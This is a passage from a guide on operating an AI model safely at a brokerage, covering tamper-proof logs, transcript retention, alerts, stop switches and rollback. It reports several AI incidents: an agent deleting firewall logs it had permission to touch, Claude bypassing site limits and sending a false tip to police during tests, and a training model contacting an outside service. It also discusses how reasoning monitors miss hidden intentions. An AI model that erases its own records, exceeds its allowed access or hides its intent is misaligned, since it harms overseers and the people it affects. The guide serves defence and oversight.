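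The assistant must not be able to change its own log. The agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. OpenAI's training guidelines, described in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, suggest write-once storage, which also prevents accidental edits.

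It is harder to decide how much text to keep. The brokerage's ordinary logs record which items the model read but not their contents, because a full log would be a second copy of customers' private information. But the contents can matter. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, so a firm that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had no transcript to examine.

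The brokerage can set the retention period according to what the assistant did in a session. It keeps the full text for 180 days if the assistant prepared an order, sent something out, wrote to memory or had a request refused. It also keeps a random 1% of the other sessions for 180 days, and the rest for 14. If 5% of sessions fall into the first group, the store holds about 24 days' worth of text instead of 180. The text sits in a separate encrypted store that two employees have to open together. The store is still worth stealing, and the brokerage may not be able to investigate an old complaint about an ordinary answer. A firm whose assistant only discusses public news could reasonably keep everything.

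### Alerts

An alert needs a named recipient and a first action that doesn't depend on a long discussion.

| Event | First action | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| An executed order without a confirmation | Software stops all orders | On-call engineer and head of trading operations |
| Somebody uses a decoy key | Software stops the assistant | On-call engineer |
| Five refused requests for other customers' records in one session | Software ends the session and blocks its memory writes | On-call engineer |
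| A reference question fails two nights running | Nobody releases a new version until an engineer finds the cause | Product manager |
| Errors exceed the weekly limit | An employee reads every error | Product manager |

The first three rows follow the agencies' advice to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The assistant's actions trigger these restrictions, which matters because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only when the reasoning reveals the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor when its reasoning states an intention to cheat than when its reasoning omits the intention.

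Many alerts are ambiguous, so the brokerage also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI uses for its research. When a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Teams that had to prove a violation before acting would usually let the activity continue.

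OpenAI estimates that this monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. The brokerage can avoid most of that increase by using ordinary code to check the events in its table. It might use a model to read only the sessions that prepare orders.

### Approval by habit

The brokerage already plants faulty drafts among the email replies that employees approve, to test whether employees catch them. It can also use the logs to find replies approved too quickly to have been read, such as a 150-word reply approved two seconds after it appears. The software can count these approvals and alert the employee's manager when they exceed, say, 5% of the employee's total in a week.

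At 30 seconds each, the employee needs more than three hours to read 400 drafts a day. If 1% of the drafts are faulty and the employee catches 70% of those, the employee stops about three bad replies a day and misses one. The review is worth three hours if a bad reply could reveal someone's holdings, but probably not if it could only misstate the office's opening hours. The brokerage could skip approval for drafts that contain only approved standard text and spend the time on the others. The agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

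### Stopping the system

OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping jobs on its research computers, on 9 November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identifier when it starts and includes it in every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or monitoring system orders the job to stop, the software refuses its requests. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly write and change the code of individual jobs, while all requests to models pass through a few central routes.

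The job's output stops at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay occurs because the software caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software rejects every request.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which can be much longer. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts an incident from September, when a model in training contacted an outside service. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand about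 two and a half hours later.

A faster switch alone would have saved little of that time, because the people on duty didn't know they were supposed to use it. At the brokerage, the on-call engineer and the head of trading operations can each stop the assistant without asking anyone, and neither has to justify a false alarm. A different person has to approve the restart. They practise once a month and time the exercise from the first alert. The exercise also shows whether the automatic stop still works.

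The brokerage's stop switch belongs in the account service, the order system and the gateway to the model, where the assistant can't affect it. All three check for a stop signal on every request, because the ten-minute tokens may still be valid after someone uses the switch. Separate settings stop orders, access to account data, or everything. No setting recalls orders that have already reached the exchange, so the head of trading operations has to try to cancel those directly.

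### Returning to a known good state

Engineers should copy the logs and the memory store before they delete the bad entry and switch the assistant back on, because that entry may be the only evidence of how the attack worked.

Next they revoke every credential that the assistant's software held, including short-lived tokens, the longer-lived ones that can obtain new tokens, and keys for outside services. Any key or password that appeared in a context window needs replacing too, even if nobody seems to have used it.

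Then they remove the tainted memory. The records of origin let them find the false entry, its summaries and anything else derived from it. They also have to quarantine the email or page the entry came from, or the assistant may read it again and save the same thing. If they can't tell which entries are false, they restore the whole store from a copy made before the first suspicious one. Customers then lose the genuine notes saved after that copy, which is another reason to store little.

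The agencies recommend being able to return an agent to a version with known good behaviour. For the brokerage, a version means the model, the prompts, the tool list, the access rules and the search index together. Restoring last month's prompt while keeping this month's model would create an untested combination. The provider may also have retired the old model, so the brokerage keeps a second model, from a different provider, that has passed the same tests. It may be less capable, but customers can use it while the engineers fix the problem.

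Before customers can use the restored assistant, it has to pass the access tests, withstand the planted attacks and answer the reference questions correctly. The brokerage then restores its functions in stages, starting with public news and ending with orders, and keeps the automatic restart off throughout. Microsoft accidentally put its chatbot Tay back online during testing, about a week after withdrawing it, and had to take it down again.

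Restoring the software doesn't reverse what the assistant did, so someone has to go through the logs for the affected period, correct the orders and replies, and tell the people concerned. On 7 October, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that Claude had sent them a false tip, which the company had discovered nine days earlier. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police had known nothing about the tip, and then found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection, and the harm stayed small because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control.

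Anthropic ended the automated process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the company's new blocking measures stopped all the known cases in its tests. That is a sensible first test, but measures designed after an incident ought to stop that incident, so the result is much weaker evidence that they would stop a new one.

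The brokerage requires its model provider to report a breach within a day, and it should hold itself to the same deadline with its customers. It will rarely know the full cause by then, but a short notice listing which records or orders may be affected and what the customer should check is more useful than a complete account sent over a week later.
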